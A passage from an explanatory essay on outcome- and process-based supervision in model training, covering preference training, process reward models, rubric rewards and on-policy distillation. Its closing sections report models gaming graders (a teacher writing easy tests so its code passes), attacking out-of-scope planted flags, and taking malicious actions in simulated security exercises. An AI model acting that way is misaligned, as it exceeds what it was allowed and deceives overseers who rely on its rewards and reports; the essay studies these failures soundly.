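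The comparison does not isolate the effect of the filter, because the two sets also had different authors. Another of their models first imitated people's solutions, then its own filtered solutions. The second stage reduced its final-answer error from 22.3% to 20.2%, while the share of right answers with a wrong step rose from 11.4% to 12.1%, which could be chance. The same outcome filter apparently did little harm to a model that had already learned from people how to write a solution. A filter can only choose among the solutions a model produces, and these depend on the model's earlier training.

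The researchers class this method as outcome-based, but they also made a decision by hand that was based on process and does not appear in the loss. They kept training the model that had started with people's solutions on its own solutions from earlier rounds. They did not do this with the model that had started with only five worked examples, because its early solutions contained many wrong steps that they did not want it to copy.

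Recent filters can check both the result and parts of the process. *Dr.Credit* (2026), a method for training research agents, had the agent imitate 1,505 trajectories in which another model, GLM-5.2, answered research questions. To be kept, a trajectory had to end in a report that scored at least 0.65 on a rubric, which is a list of criteria for a good response. It also needed valid tool calls and between 4 and 18 rounds of research. The loss was again ordinary imitation, so these checks affected training through the choice of data.

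### A reply is both a product and a step

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of replies and a reward model learns to predict their choices. Its scores then serve as rewards. The usual formula for the probability that a rater prefers reply A to reply B is

σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z)

and r is the reward model's score. If raters prefer A 80% of the time, A's score should be higher by log 4, or about 1.39.

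Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on the same comparisons without a separate reward model. For a preferred reply y⁺ and a rejected reply y⁻, it minimizes

−log σ(β log [π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)] − β log [π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻)])

where π_ref is the model before this training. With β=1, doubling the probability of the preferred reply and halving that of the rejected one lowers the loss from 0.69 to 0.22.

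Suppose a pupil asks an AI tutor for help with the baker's problem. One reply explains why the answer is 9, and another asks the pupil how many rolls the baker made altogether. When a rater picks one of these, the supervision is outcome-based within the reply, because the rater judges the finished text without marking any of its sentences and training credits the whole text.

But the reply is also one step in a lesson. If the rater prefers the question because it is a sensible way to teach, they endorse that step before anyone knows whether the pupil will learn from it. The method is process-based across the lesson as long as training does not add the ratings of later replies to this reply's reward. Rewarding every reply for the pupil's score on a test next week would make the method outcome-based for both the reply and the lesson.

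Many models also write out their reasoning before they reply. If raters see only the reply, training rewards the reasoning only for the reply it led to, however carefully the raters consider the tutor's teaching method.

Preference training also discards the raters' reasons. In *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) rank training methods by how much written feedback they preserve. Training on whole critiques preserves the most, process supervision less, and preference training the least. A reviewer might write that one response is better because it handles an unusual case, but a preference pair records only which response won. The model may then learn from some other difference between the two, such as length.

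DPO can also train a model on results without human raters. Tayal and colleagues describe a coding agent that tries to fix a reported bug, runs tests and revises its work. Developers can later use its successful and failed attempts for preference training. The loss could be the same as for the tutor's replies, but the preferences would come from test results instead of people's opinions about how to teach.

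Feedback from a constitution mostly changes who judges the replies. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model compares replies using principles people wrote, and its choices replace some human ratings. A principle can concern results, such as preferring the reply with the right answer, or conduct, such as preferring the reply that admits what it doesn't know. Either way, the comparison produces a preference for one whole reply. The method also has a supervised stage, where the model criticizes and rewrites its own replies and learns to imitate the new versions. Here too, we can learn little from the loss alone, because the principles affect training through the data.

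### When step scores become a single score

Training with a PRM does not always give each step its own credit. *VeriGate* describes a common practice of combining a PRM's step scores into one reward for the whole solution, by taking the lowest score or multiplying them all. If a PRM gave the two lines of the baker's Solution C scores of 0.9 and 0.1, their product would be 0.09, and the correct multiplication would get as little credit as the wrong subtraction. The PRM still scores each step for correctness, but the reward is as coarse as one for the final answer. In *VeriGate*'s experiments, when a model was trained directly on such combined scores, the PRM's scores rose while the model's accuracy stayed flat.

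Choosing among finished solutions also requires combining the step scores into one. The model cannot learn to exploit the PRM in this case, because its weights do not change, but a search through many samples can still find solutions that the PRM scores too highly. Uesato and colleagues also used a reward model to select the best version of each successive line of a solution. This uses step scores more directly, but final-answer error was one to two percentage points higher than with selection among complete solutions.

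### Rubrics that score the method and the result

Rubrics extend reinforcement learning to open-ended tasks where no program can check the answer. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a language model judges a response on each criterion and the judgements are combined into one reward. The reward depends heavily on how well the model judges.

The instructions for writing rubrics in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) define four categories: essential facts and safety checks, important reasoning or completeness, optional style or depth, and common pitfalls. If a question requires a particular final answer, that answer becomes an essential criterion. If the reasoning should come before the answer, that becomes an important one. A single rubric can therefore cover both the method and the result, as in this invented example for the baker's problem:

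| Criterion | Weight | Solution A (24, then 9) | Solution B (26, then 9) | Solution C (24, then 8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the answer 9 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Works out that the baker made 24 rolls | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Contains no false calculation | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 10 | 5 | 3 |

Solution B beats Solution C by 5 to 3. If we swap the first two weights, C beats B by the same margin. How process-based the reward is depends on the weights, so we can't tell just from knowing that it uses a rubric. Even a simple check of the final answer is in effect a rubric with one criterion.

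Rubrics can also be useful when an answer key exists. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) discusses rubrics for mathematics that penalize spurious reasoning steps that a check of the final answer would miss. Such a rubric would mark down Solution B.

Even when a rubric assesses only method, its scores are usually combined into one number. *APTER* (2026), which builds rubrics from expert knowledge, describes rubric rewards as finer-grained because they score specific criteria for reasoning and for compliance with a field's rules. Its reinforcement learning version still combines these scores into a single reward for the whole response, so the reward doesn't show which sentence earned it. *Dr.Credit* addresses this by keeping a reward for the finished report and adding separate credit for steps in the research.

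A rubric can also be used in several kinds of training. *APTER* can use the scores as rewards or to select examples for imitation. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) compares reinforcement learning on rubric scores with two alternatives. One fine-tunes a model on about 26,000 responses, each the best of six according to a rubric, and the other gives rubric information to a teacher model that guides the student. The losses differ while a rubric always supplies the judgement, which is the reverse of the comparison between people's solutions and filtered ones. If the rubric judges results, all three methods train on a judgement of results.

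Rewards can also include terms that fit neither category well. In the same experiments, training with the rubric judge penalized responses longer than 4,096 tokens, with the penalty rising linearly to 0.5 at 8,192 tokens. This penalty depends only on the response's length, not on whether the steps were sound or the answer was right.

### A teacher that scores every token

Distillation trains a student model to match the probabilities that a teacher model gives to each possible next token. In the simplest version, the student imitates text that the teacher wrote. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text itself and the teacher scores it. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, a post from an AI company, uses a reward for each token that is equivalent to

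rₜ = log π_teacher(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) − log π_student(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁)

Suppose the student writes 4×6=26. The student gave the 26 a probability of 0.2, and the teacher gives it 0.01, so the reward for that token is log(0.01/0.2), or about −3. The student then subtracts 15 and writes 11. Given the mistaken 26, the teacher assigns 11 a probability of 0.98, and the student assigns it 0.95. The reward is about +0.03, so training does not penalize the final answer even though it is wrong.

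Thinking Machines gives a real example of the same effect. The right answer to a question about ice cubes in a frying pan was 0 because they melt, but the student treated it as pure arithmetic. The largest penalties fell on the words that began its mistaken lines of thought. Its wrong final answer got no penalty because it followed predictably from the rest.

On-policy distillation is, in form, about as process-based as a method can be. Every token has its own score, and no score depends on whether the answer is right. Thinking Machines set the discount factor γ to 0, so a token gets no credit for later ones, and found that a higher γ did not improve performance. The company compares the method to process reward modelling. Ye and colleagues divide process supervision into direct scoring of steps and redistribution of credit for outcomes, and they class on-policy distillation as direct scoring.

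The basis of the scores is harder to classify, because it depends on how the teacher learned. A teacher trained on people's solutions will tend to favour methods that people use, while one trained on final answers will favour whatever led to right answers, including any faulty steps that the reward did not penalise. *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation* (2026) describes a pipeline of the second kind, in which developers use GRPO to train separate specialists to maximise reward on their own tasks, then distil them all into one student. The student's scores do not depend on the results of its own attempts, but they reflect preferences that the teachers learned from the results of theirs.

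Thinking Machines calls the reward "unhackable" because a high score always corresponds to behaviour to which the teacher assigns high probability. This protects the student only if the teacher behaves well. Suppose a teacher has learned to write easy tests so that its own program will pass them, the kind of hack that MONA is meant to prevent. It will assign those tests a high probability, and the student will score well by copying them token by token. Limiting the student's horizon to one token does not prevent this, because the teacher's probabilities were already shaped by training over a longer horizon.

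The teacher can even be the same model as the student, with extra information. *PaperGym* (2026) describes self-distillation in which the teacher sees the answer and the student sees only the problem. In the baker example, the teacher would be a copy of the model with the number 9 in its prompt. Its detailed guidance would draw on the right answer but, unlike in filtered imitation, would not depend on whether the student's own attempt reached 9. *PaperGym* also uses rubrics as the extra information, and notes that such a teacher can leak things the student should not know, so these methods typically need ways to hide or limit parts of the guidance.

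On-policy distillation is appealing partly because it can take less compute than reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines cites results from the Qwen3 team, who brought a small model to 67.6% on the 2024 AIME with 17,920 GPU hours of reinforcement learning. On-policy distillation from a similar starting point reached 74.4% with 1,800 GPU hours.

### What developers disclose about their pipelines

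Developers combine these methods in stages, so one label rarely fits a finished model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes one such process in fair detail. DeepSeek trained specialist models for areas such as mathematics and coding. It fine-tuned each one, then applied GRPO with rewards chosen for its area. According to the report, rules or test cases are effective for tasks that are easy to verify. For tasks that are hard to verify, DeepSeek replaced the usual RLHF reward model with a language model that evaluates trajectories using rubrics. The model being trained is also the judge, and reinforcement learning improves both its answers and its judging. The description of the judge does not specify how much weight the rubrics give to method and how much to results. DeepSeek also used different length penalties to produce versions that reason for longer or shorter.

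A final stage merged more than ten of these teachers into one student, replacing the mixed reinforcement learning that DeepSeek had used for its previous model. The student writes its own trajectories and minimizes

Σᵢ wᵢ × D_KL(π_student ‖ π_teacher i)

where D_KL measures how far the student's token probabilities are from those of teacher i, and wᵢ is that teacher's weight. This formula contains no reward for a right answer. The last stage is therefore process-based in form, while the abilities it passes on come partly from training on outcomes.

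*Motif 3* (2026) and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describe similar final stages. Motif's developers switched off grading by the environment so that the student would not be trained on rewards for correct results.

| Report | Teachers | What the student learns from |
|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-V4* | more than ten specialists, trained by fine-tuning and then GRPO | the teachers' probabilities for every possible next token |
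| *Motif 3* | seven specialists, including six trained with GRPO | one teacher's probability for each token the student wrote |
| *Beam Model Technical Report* | one expert in reasoning and agent tasks, and one in helpfulness, safety and conversation | one teacher's probabilities for every possible next token |

System cards, the safety reports that companies publish with new models, contain less about training methods. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the company's models learn to reason through reinforcement learning. OpenAI also taught Astra with many examples of how the company's written principles, the Model Spec, apply to real situations. Training penalizes cheating and unauthorized actions, and OpenAI is "fairly confident" that it did not put significant pressure on the chain of thought by grading it directly.

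OpenAI's training was therefore process-based for some of the model's actions, but OpenAI tried to avoid judging what the model wrote while thinking. The card's account of training does not specify whether a penalty applies to the forbidden action or to the whole attempt, so we cannot tell how finely OpenAI divided this part of the reward.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes post-training aimed at the values in Claude's constitution. Crowd workers helped improve Anthropic's models by selecting preferred responses, evaluating safety and trying to provoke failures. The card also reviews reward hacking in reinforcement learning environments, so the training included reinforcement learning. But its section on training does not name the algorithms or explain how the parts fit together. The constitution could supply preferences, rubric criteria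 or examples to imitate, and each would belong in a different row of the table of methods.

### A rule for choosing, and where it strains

Uesato and colleagues generally recommend outcome-based feedback when a reliable and complete measure of success is available, and process-based feedback otherwise. For example, outcome-based feedback suits a puzzle whose solution a program can fully check. It suits question answering less well, because users find it hard to rely on even a correct answer without seeing its sources.

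A measure can be reliable and complete but still give a model nothing to learn from. *VeriGate* reports that a 1.5-billion-parameter model failed every attempt on 82.9% of the problems in DAPO-MATH, a difficult set. One pass of GRPO training on final answers reduced this only to 78.2%. The rule recommends outcome feedback for these problems because a program can check the answers, yet a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. *VeriGate* then falls back on a PRM, but the PRM was much less accurate on DAPO-MATH, where the model most needed it, than on easier problems, and it gave many correct solutions low scores.

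For agents, the difficulty is knowing whether a measure is complete. ExploitGym is a set of security exercises in which an agent must break into a program and retrieve a hidden string called a flag. Checking the flag is easy to automate. OpenAI took some of the hardest exercises and planted a flag in the surrounding infrastructure, which was easier to attack but outside the assigned task. At maximum reasoning effort, an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, mounted a substantial attack on the planted targets 55.4% of the time. GPT-6 Astra never did, and captured the real flag legitimately 1.3% of the time. A grader that checked only for a flag could have rewarded the forbidden attacks and given Astra almost no reward.

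A defender of the rule could reply that a measure is incomplete if it ignores how the agent got the flag. The developer could then add a penalty for attacks outside the task. Uesato and colleagues themselves doubt this approach in the case of tampering, because it works only for misconduct that people can detect and may fix the most noticeable problems while leaving subtler ones.

OpenAI did not train Astra on this trap, but used it to test whether penalties for cheating on other tasks would carry over. A separate test by the UK AI Security Institute suggests that they carried over only partly. The institute gave Astra simulated security exercises in which internet access appeared to be on by accident. Astra took malicious actions, such as attacking outside software projects, in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly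 ruled it out. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, so these figures may not predict its behaviour on a real network.

To make the measure complete, a developer would have to anticipate every unacceptable way of getting the flag and check for each one. The outcome measure would then include a judgement of the process.
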